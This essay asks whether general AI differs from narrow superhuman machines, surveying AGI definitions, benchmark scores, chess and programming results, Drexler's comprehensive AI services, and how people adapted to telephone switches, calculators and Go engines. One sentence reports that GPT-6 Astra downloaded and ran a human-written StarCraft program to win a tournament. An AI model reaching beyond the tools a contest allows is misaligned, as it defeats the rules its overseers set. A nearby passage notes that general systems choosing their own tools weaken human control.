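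With only two columns, the table treats breadth as something that a system either has or lacks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that breadth comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels above zero:

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
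|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work across several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work across the majority of human cognitive domains | – |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | – |

A calculator is G.1, or perhaps G.2 if each operation counts as a separate task. An educated adult is at most G.4, since nobody can do everything that people collectively can. GPT-5 is at least G.3.

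These levels separate AlphaGo from a self-driving car, which the two-column table would not. They are less useful at the upper end, where ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level, partly because "work across" a domain doesn't specify how well a system must perform. A chatbot that writes bad contracts, bad poems and bad code is very general if the standard is low enough, but it may have no breadth if it has to beat the median lawyer, poet and programmer. A breadth rating therefore means little without a performance threshold, and the strength of the scheme by Morris and colleagues is that it includes one.

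### Testing machines as psychologists test people

Psychologists have measured general ability in people for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses their tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests vary together. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the score, and 100% would mean AGI.

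Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not a calculator. The last column gives the highest score a basic calculator could get under their rules.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Calculator, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 0% |
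| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **2%** |

The calculator gets one point for evaluating expressions with numbers of up to five digits. It misses the other arithmetic point, which is for word problems, because it can't read them. It could get a second point for doing basic arithmetic quickly, but even that is generous, because some of the examples involve sorting numbers and somebody would have to key in every question. Being billions of times as fast as a person earns nothing extra, because each ability has a maximum score. AlphaFold would score zero because it can't take any of the tests.

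Most educated adults would probably score below 100%, although by definition they should reach it. Full marks for algebra require solving competition-level problems, and full marks for science require the equivalent of top grades in two Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than anyone with a degree.

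GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. The questions for this ability include recalling the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before, or applying a new accounting format that colleagues discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on a reasoning test that requires working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback alone, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

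Developers can partly hide the memory problem by giving a model a very long text to work from, or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. A model that rereads a whole project each morning can seem to remember it, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take weeks.

GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't show that it is a little over halfway to AGI, because the total depends on how the scores are combined. Weighting the domains equally is a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and so is adding the scores up. They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. If each system were scored by its worst domain, GPT-5 would get zero, the same as the calculator. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile, and warn that a system with a total of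 90% but no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

These figures are also a poor measure of AI progress since 2025. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proves famous theorems would score no higher there. The 43 missing points are mostly in memory, vision, hearing and speed. Progress in these areas seems incomplete, since Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear limitations of 2026 models.

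The same year, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed another set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it too. Legg co-wrote both this paper and the one on levels, so the Google DeepMind proposals are not independent.

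They mainly criticize earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid comparisons with people. They want a large, representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education to take the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions. The tests should be private, so that no system can train on them, and an independent party should check the results. Each system then gets a percentile for each faculty instead of a total score.

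Arithmetic isn't one of the ten faculties, so a calculator would score at or near the bottom on all of them. Half of adults are above the median on any one faculty, but few would be above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman called the *g*-factor, so the true share must be higher, though still below half. A machine that passed the median on every faculty would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

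Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, so they don't rate GPT-5. They say that good tests are especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues switch tools off for arithmetic and for most tests of knowledge, because they want to measure the model's own abilities. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with whatever its developers have built in, since that is what people will use. They admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They say that, at a minimum, the people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

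### The bar for superintelligence

None of these tests of human ability can measure a machine beyond the 100th percentile. Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence by comparison with organisations. On virtually all tasks that people care about, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With 20,000 experts, that would mean outperforming 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less.

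The date keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with no limit on its technology could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improved the results. They rejected this partly because people might keep adding something useful for a long time, which could make the standard much higher.

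Under this definition the calculator isn't superhuman even at arithmetic, because the experts of 2010 have computers. Running the comparison directly is impractical, since it would mean isolating 20,000 experts for a decade with 2010 technology. The history of a famous problem can serve as a rough substitute. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians had worked on such questions for decades without settling them, though never as one coordinated team. AI has arguably met the standard on that problem, but a superintelligence would have to do the same in medicine, engineering, law and nearly everything else.

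## Whether the line between narrow and general holds

Every measure of generality puts a calculator at or near the bottom, but GPT-5 and even an educated adult rank differently depending on the measure. Two papers from 2026 argue that the distinction between narrow and general is itself flawed. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can measure breadth. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, argues that people are specialists too, and that specialised machines will beat general ones.

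### Too many tasks to weigh

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Their argument has four steps:

1. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and any being succeeds in only a few of them. People do well in cities but would achieve almost nothing on the sea floor.
2. Success at one task is a poor guide to success at another once you compare different species or machines. IQ puzzles may predict a person's other abilities, but a language model can do well on them and lack those abilities.
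3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list all these tasks and weight them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and another formula, just as reasonable, would give a very different number.
4. So there is no single scale that runs from narrow to general, and no sharp break between the two. Every mind is narrow in some ways.

They therefore describe AI as "strange" rather than as less or more intelligent than humans. It combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, and they expect this to continue. They think a machine with extraordinary strengths and some lasting gaps is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything.

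The first three steps seem right, but they support a weaker conclusion than the fourth, because some pairs of systems can't be ranked by breadth but others can. Suppose a person scores 0.5 on each of 1,000 tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1, and a calculator scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the rest. The calculator has the higher weighted average only if those four tasks carry more than half of the total weight, which hardly anyone would accept. But a machine that scores 1 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half ties with the person when the weights are equal, and a tiny change in the weights decides which of them is ahead.

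Today's language models are more like the second machine, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a good case against ranking them above or below people. The case doesn't extend to calculators, or to chess machines and self-driving cars, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

Someone still has to choose the 1,000 tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that a list of human tasks is biased towards what people happen to be good at. A dolphin would write a different list. Their objection is fair against a universal ranking of minds, but the bias is harmless when the question is whether machines can take over human work. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties that also measures breadth against people, without adding up the scores. They argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality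 of human intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on a single scale, because a curve of exponential growth needs one quantity on its vertical axis. Good's original argument doesn't need a single scale, because it requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which is one family of tasks.

### People as specialists

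Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, begin by arguing that evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and that people notice what they can do more easily than what they can't. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but plays far worse than a good program, so he is good at chess only compared with other people.

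Their second premise is that resources are finite, so a machine that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. The third is that competition, in markets as in nature, rewards whatever performs best at the tasks that matter. They conclude that specialized machines will win. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would predict protein structures as well.

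For mathematical support they cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search. Let *X* be a finite set of candidate answers, and let *f* be a function that gives each candidate a score from a finite set *Y*. A search algorithm *a* tests candidates one at a time, chooses each one in light of the scores so far, and never tests the same one twice. After *m* tests it has a list of scores, *d*. For any two algorithms, any *m* and any list *d*,

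Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

where each sum runs over every possible function from *X* to *Y*. In other words, if all functions count equally, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given list of scores, so no algorithm does better than another on average.

Suppose each of three boxes contains a 0 or a 1, and you want to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whichever box you open first, you find a 1 in four of the eight cases. If you open two, you find at least one 1 in six of them, however you choose the second. No strategy for choosing boxes helps, because across all eight cases, opening one box gives you no information about the others.

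The theorem favours neither specialised nor general methods. Nearly all of the functions in the sum are patternless, whereas proteins and languages have regularities that a method can exploit. One method could beat another on every problem people will ever face and still have the same total, because it does worse on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a method succeeds by fitting its problems, but those problems could be protein folding alone or all the work that people do.

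Goldfeder and colleagues also make the simpler argument that a machine dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and learning one can help with others, as reading helps in both law and nursing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Some large models deal with this by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly take that as evidence for specialisation, but it also means that one general system can contain many specialised parts.

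Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in a post on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence, because their time, memory and attention are limited and they can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

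The reply is correct, but it sets a standard that no finite machine could meet. Just ten yes-or-no inputs can form 1,024 patterns, and there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> ways, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, to assign a yes or a no to every pattern. Falling short of that standard doesn't make people narrow in the way a calculator is. Hassabis's standard is too loose, because it ignores limits that matter a great deal in practice, such as the five years a person might need to learn Finnish before they could translate it.

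The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. Such a machine would be general by almost anyone's definition. They say their objection is about more than wording, because they think the word "general" leads researchers to copy people and commit to a single design. But that objection concerns how to build broad systems, and doesn't change the difference between broad systems and calculators.

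### Brilliant at mathematics, middling at chess

Their prediction that specialists win holds in chess. One public leaderboard rates language models by having them play each other and chess programs of known strength. The model receives the position and the moves so far as text and replies with a move, without access to a chess engine. If the move is illegal, it gets one more try before it forfeits. The ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess, a popular chess site.

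| Player | Setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | Medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | High | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (September 2023) | – | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Program that moves at random | – | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 |
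| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | High | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |

With so few games, the order of the top three is uncertain. A rating near 2000 on this scale is roughly a decent club player's, though the leaderboard's author expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a weakness. Progress has also been erratic. GPT-5.5 played no better than a program choosing moves at random, and a model from 2023 outscored most of its successors.

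Stockfish is far stronger than a language model, but the exact size of the gap is unclear. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between engines, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905. GPT-6 Astra's 1996 can't be subtracted from that, because a rating only has meaning relative to the other players on the same list. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to stop readers from treating it as a human rating. Even ratings of the same engine differ between lists. Pohl rates the previous version, Stockfish 18, at 3875, while Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess with altered starting positions.

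Older results support the same conclusion. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won an August 2025 contest, also played with text input and no tools, with an estimated human rating of 1686. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that models that reasoned well on other tasks were less impressive at chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. The best current models are rated well above Maia-1100, so this result is out of date.

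The same GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A person who could do that would probably become a strong chess player with some practice. The models are probably weak at chess because of their training, since a fairly small transformer trained only on positions scored by Stockfish has reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without looking ahead.

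Language models also fail at things that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when each had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try.

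Some of that fall is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The fall still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) cites another test, BLINK, which turned classic computer-vision tasks into questions and showed a large gap between people and models.

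*Humanity's First Exam* can't show how common such failures are. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a reader. They were deliberately looking for failures, much as Wang and colleagues were with KataGo. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Miscounting mugs is weak evidence that a model isn't general, though it is good evidence that the model can't yet be trusted to count warehouse stock.

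### A general model overtakes a specialist

A general model has beaten a specialist in programming contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The specialist, o1-ioi, was the general model o1 with extra training on programming and a selection procedure that engineers designed for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The procedure then ran them on test inputs, grouped those with matching outputs, and ranked the groups to decide which programs to submit.

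Under contest rules, with a ten-hour limit and up to 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Picking 50 programs at random would have scored 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the special procedure. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

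The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being general, because OpenAI had trained o3 for longer and on more recent data, and ran it after the contest. Specialisation did help o1. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the general o1 had a rating of 1673, and the extra training and selection procedure raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724.

Nothing similar has happened in chess, where engines are still far ahead of language models almost thirty years after Deep Blue. This is probably because AI companies care much more about programming and train their general models heavily on it. Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that, with the same resources, a specialist will usually be better at its own task. But in practice the resources are rarely the same, and a specialist's lead may last only until the next general model comes out.

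### Machines that use other machines

When a language model uses a calculator to multiply, Burnell and colleagues would credit the whole system with the right answer, partly because companies often don't disclose what is inside their products and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a test of a system's memory for history becomes a test of searching if the system can look up historical events.

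The answer doesn't affect whether the system is general, because its generality comes from the model. The model recognises that a mortgage question involves compound interest, decides what to enter and explains the result. The calculator only makes the arithmetic more accurate, so without it the system would be just as able to attempt other work.

A system isn't general just because it contains a language model, either. Princeton researchers built Queen, a program that plays chess and explains its moves in words, by connecting a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports ratings of 2987 for the network and 2697 for Queen. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen writes fluent English, but its chess skill comes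 from a narrow machine that people chose and installed.

General models can also find narrow tools for themselves. In a StarCraft tournament for AI models, GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded and ran a leading program written by people (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft by Stealing a Human-Created*, 2026).

A model that can write software can also build its own tools. On hard contest problems, o3 often wrote a slow, simple second program to check the answers of its fast one. Similarly, a strong coding model asked to play chess could write an engine and play the engine's moves. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that writing a program much stronger than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. They offer this as evidence of human limits, but it also suggests how a general system could get around its own. The engine would be narrow, and without it the model would still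 play like a club player. Together they would have a superhuman skill that the model's developers never gave it, whereas AlphaZero had no way to add skills by writing programs.

One protection that comes with narrow machines is that people decide where the output goes. That protection weakens when a general system picks its own tools and acts on their output, because people have handed it part of the decision.

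In 2019, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how a very large set of narrow tools might take the place of a general model. He called the idea "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can keep growing until it covers any task that people want done. Drexler argued that such a collection could provide the abilities people expect from superintelligence without a single agent that pursues its own goals.

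Whether such a collection is general depends on whether a person or software runs it. If a person has to choose the services and connect them, it is a very good set of narrow tools. If software can take a request, choose the services and commission any that are missing, the collection can perform tasks that nobody built it for. That makes it a general system, even though every part is narrow. Proposals to build only narrow systems would have to account for this, because inspecting each part separately would not reveal it.

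Drexler's model separates the breadth of a system's abilities from whether it has long-term goals, which people often conflate. A broad collection of services could lack such goals, and each service would be easier to test than one machine that does everything. A common objection is that developers will find a single agent cheaper or more effective than thousands of services that have to be coordinated. So far the evidence is mixed. One language model now does translation, coding and much else that used to require separate programs, which is consistent with the objection. But companies also sell these models for limited jobs and connect them to specialised tools, which looks more like Drexler's model.

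### A test that doesn't need a scale

One practical way to draw the line is to give a machine a task its developers didn't prepare it for, and see how far it gets without anyone rebuilding it. Stockfish can't plan a holiday, because there is no way to enter the request. Queen can talk, but only about chess. GPT-6 Astra can try to plan the holiday, fill in a tax return and play chess. If it plays badly, it may be able to write a program that plays well.

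Generality is a matter of degree. It depends on how many new tasks a machine can take on, how reliably it does them, and what tools and permissions it has, so the same model is more general with a computer to run code on than without one. No sharp threshold separates narrow systems from general ones, and a self-driving car is a borderline case. But calculators, chess engines and AlphaFold are clearly narrow, because none of them could move on to a second kind of work by itself. These are the machines people have in mind when they say that society has coped with superhuman machines before.

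## How people adapted to machines that beat them at one thing

The argument from calculators, that society coped with them and so will cope with general systems, has four steps:

1. Machines have long outperformed people at important mental tasks.
2. Society adapted to those machines without special preparation.
3. General systems are the same kind of thing in the respects that matter.
4. So society needs no special preparation for general systems.

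Premise 1 is true. Premise 3 is open to serious doubt, because a machine that can do nearly everything may leave people with less to fall back on. Premise 2 combines two claims, that society adapted and that it didn't prepare. It is easy to accept without checking, perhaps because hardly anyone remembers the calculator as a disaster. It is also vague about who counts as society, which matters because a country's employment rate can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never do.

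### Human computers

Before electronic computers, scientists organised large calculations much like factory work. *When Computers Were Human*, the Mathematical Association of America's review of David Alan Grier's history, describes offices where planners with some mathematical training broke a calculation into small steps for other people to carry out. Most of those people were high school graduates who needed a job.

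Human computers used mechanical calculating machines from the late 1800s. These narrow machines helped them but didn't replace them, because somebody still had to enter the numbers and carry each result to the next step. The electronic computer was a broader machine that could do any calculation someone programmed and run the whole sequence by itself. Within two decades of the Second World War, electronic computers had replaced the large offices of human computers, which, as MAA notes, had been a fixture of scientific research for more than a century.

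Communications of the ACM quotes a passage, printed in a 1953 book, about an office where roughly a third of the staff were astronomers and the rest were human computers, many of them young women with desk calculators. The writer expected machines to take over the calculations completely soon.

Some human computers moved into the new work. Light's *When Computers Were Women* describes nearly 200 young women who calculated the paths of shells for the US military during the war. The engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC, America's first electronic computer, to automate this work, and six of the women, only about 3% of the group, became its programmers. Programming later grew into a huge profession, but that growth doesn't show that the people whose work was automated got the new jobs.

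### Telephone operators

The evidence about telephone operators is much better. In the early 1900s, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did this job at some point. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, then began installing mechanical switches, which connected a local call when the caller turned a dial. The switches could do nothing else, so this is a clear case of a narrow machine taking over a very common job.

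*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares similar towns that got dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. The paper uses census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. When a town switched, the number of young women working there as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

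To find out what happened to the existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross looked for the same women in the next census, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the economists traced them through family trees that genealogists had put together online. They found about 27,000 operators and compared most of them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

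Automation made women 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later. Operators over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, became about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women of all ages who still worked became about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer women had left work anyway when they married.

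A smaller survey from the time had similar results. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor asked 78 displaced operators what they were doing a year later. Eighteen were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, but many had been unemployed for a while and were earning less.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The change removed operator jobs held by 0.66% of the white, American-born young women Feigenbaum and Gross studied. The share with any job rose by 0.03 percentage points, effectively zero, so the best estimate is that other work made up for all the lost operator jobs. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the data can't quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

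The other work was not always as good. Among young women with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries for similar pay, while teenagers more often became waitresses for less. Typical pay in the occupations young women entered fell by about 1% overall and 2% for teenagers.

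Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who would otherwise have become operators. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the growth, because telephone companies typically raised their prices when they installed the switches. In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, the same economists note that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared these opportunities for young workers had gone for good. The women already working as operators turned out to have the most to fear.

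### Calculators in schools

People worried that children who used calculators in school would lose a skill. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by comparing pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who didn't. Two meta-analyses cover most of this work. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled the results of 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) pooled the results of 54. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compares their findings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

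| Effect of using calculators in lessons | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without a calculator | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| The same, fourth grade only (ages 9–10) | −0.15 | – |
| Calculation, tested with a calculator | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

When tested without calculators, pupils who had learned with them generally did about as well as those who hadn't. The exception was fourth-graders, who scored 0.15 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil down to about the 44th percentile. That estimate comes from only seven studies, but international test results from 2007 fit the same pattern. Nine- and ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely, whereas thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds scored higher. These countries also differ in many other ways,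 so this is only supporting evidence.

The biggest gains appeared when pupils could also use calculators in the test, as you would expect, because such a test measures what the pupil and the calculator can do together. It suits finding out whether someone can work out a household budget, but a teacher who wants to know whether a child understands multiplication has to take the calculator away.

Results also depended on how teachers used the calculators. The Calculator-Aware Number project in English primary schools taught children to do sums in their heads by breaking numbers into convenient parts, and to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. A follow-up study found that these children understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it and used calculators less often than children from other schools. The project's leaders stressed that this took a carefully planned curriculum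 and that adding calculators to ordinary lessons would not be enough. In a separate five-year study, children did worse if they used calculators either on most days or only rarely.

The studies in Ellington's analysis show that children can use calculators and still learn to calculate, provided that teachers still teach them how. Most of the studies tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few tested what they remembered later, so they don't show whether adults who grew up with calculators are worse at mental arithmetic than their grandparents were.

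### Chess and Go players

Go professionals have got better since machines overtook them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had KataGo choose the move it considered best and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. The player's score was

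100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance and the player's gave 49%, the player scored 97.

Scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in their records. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap. An improvement of 0.6 points per move adds up, because each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

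Players may have improved partly by memorising the openings that machines play most often, but memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Scores also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

A bigger concern is that the study used KataGo to rate the moves. Professionals now train with similar programs, so some of the improvement could come from copying the moves those programs favor, including their mistakes. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never had access to AI. Still, a program that beats every professional in an even game probably rates their moves more accurately than another professional would. Given the timing and size of the jump, players probably did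 learn from the machines.

Not everyone welcomed the change. Lee said after his defeat that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more, but he retired in 2019, citing unbeatable AI as one reason.

Chess has become more popular since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive or duplicates, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players. But engines clearly didn't end interest in chess, and they made it easier to follow, since a beginner watching a match can see from the engine's evaluation who is ahead.

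Human chess survived the arrival of stronger machines partly because people like watching other people play, and partly because organisers banned engines from human competition. They now search players for hidden devices and check games for suspiciously accurate moves. Someone who needs a table of figures or a telephone connection has no such reason to prefer a person, so the popularity of chess is weak evidence about jobs in which the customer only wants the result.

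For some years after Deep Blue, a person and an engine working together could beat an engine playing alone. Kasparov promoted this kind of chess in 1998 with a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which position. That skill mattered less as engines improved, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best engine was usually making a mistake. People still play correspondence chess, which allows engines, but nearly all top-level games are now draws.

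In chess, a human working with an engine was stronger than the engine alone for perhaps twenty years. The advantage may last longer in other fields, because a doctor or a lawyer often knows things about a case that nobody has typed into a machine, while the board gives a chess engine all the relevant information. But people who expect humans and AI to work best together need a reason other than the early years of computer chess to think the advantage will last.

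### What helped people adapt

Young women who could no longer become operators needed other jobs, and the supply of those jobs depended on the local economy. Feigenbaum and Gross found that towns adjusted less well if they relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. In towns where the Great Depression was most severe at the start, young women's employment fell after the switches arrived because employers were not creating enough new work. It also helped young women that no machine was taking over typing or waitressing at the same time.

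People also had a lot of time to adapt. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) recounts that inventors built the first mechanical switches in the 1880s, but AT&T did not start installing them until the late 1910s. Dial telephones made up 32% of its network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and AT&T finished converting the network in 1978. It moved slowly because early switches compared badly with operators on cost and performance, and because converting a national network took decades. Although nobody planned the delay to protect operators, it meant that most towns did not lose these jobs at the same time, and a faster or cheaper machine would have given people less time to adapt.

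Mistakes were usually easy to notice, too. A caller who reaches the wrong house knows it immediately. A pupil who has learned to estimate can see that 48 × 21 should be about 1,000, so a display reading 10,080 must be wrong. A Go professional has more trouble checking KataGo's judgement of a position, but can lose at most a game by following bad advice.

Finally, people kept the important decisions. Callers chose whom to ring, teachers chose when to allow calculators, and chess organisers could refuse entry to machines that played better than any champion.

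Premise 2 is therefore too optimistic. Society adapted in that later generations found work, children still learned arithmetic and people kept playing chess. But many existing operators ended up with worse jobs or none, and their losses don't show up in the employment rate of the women who came after them.

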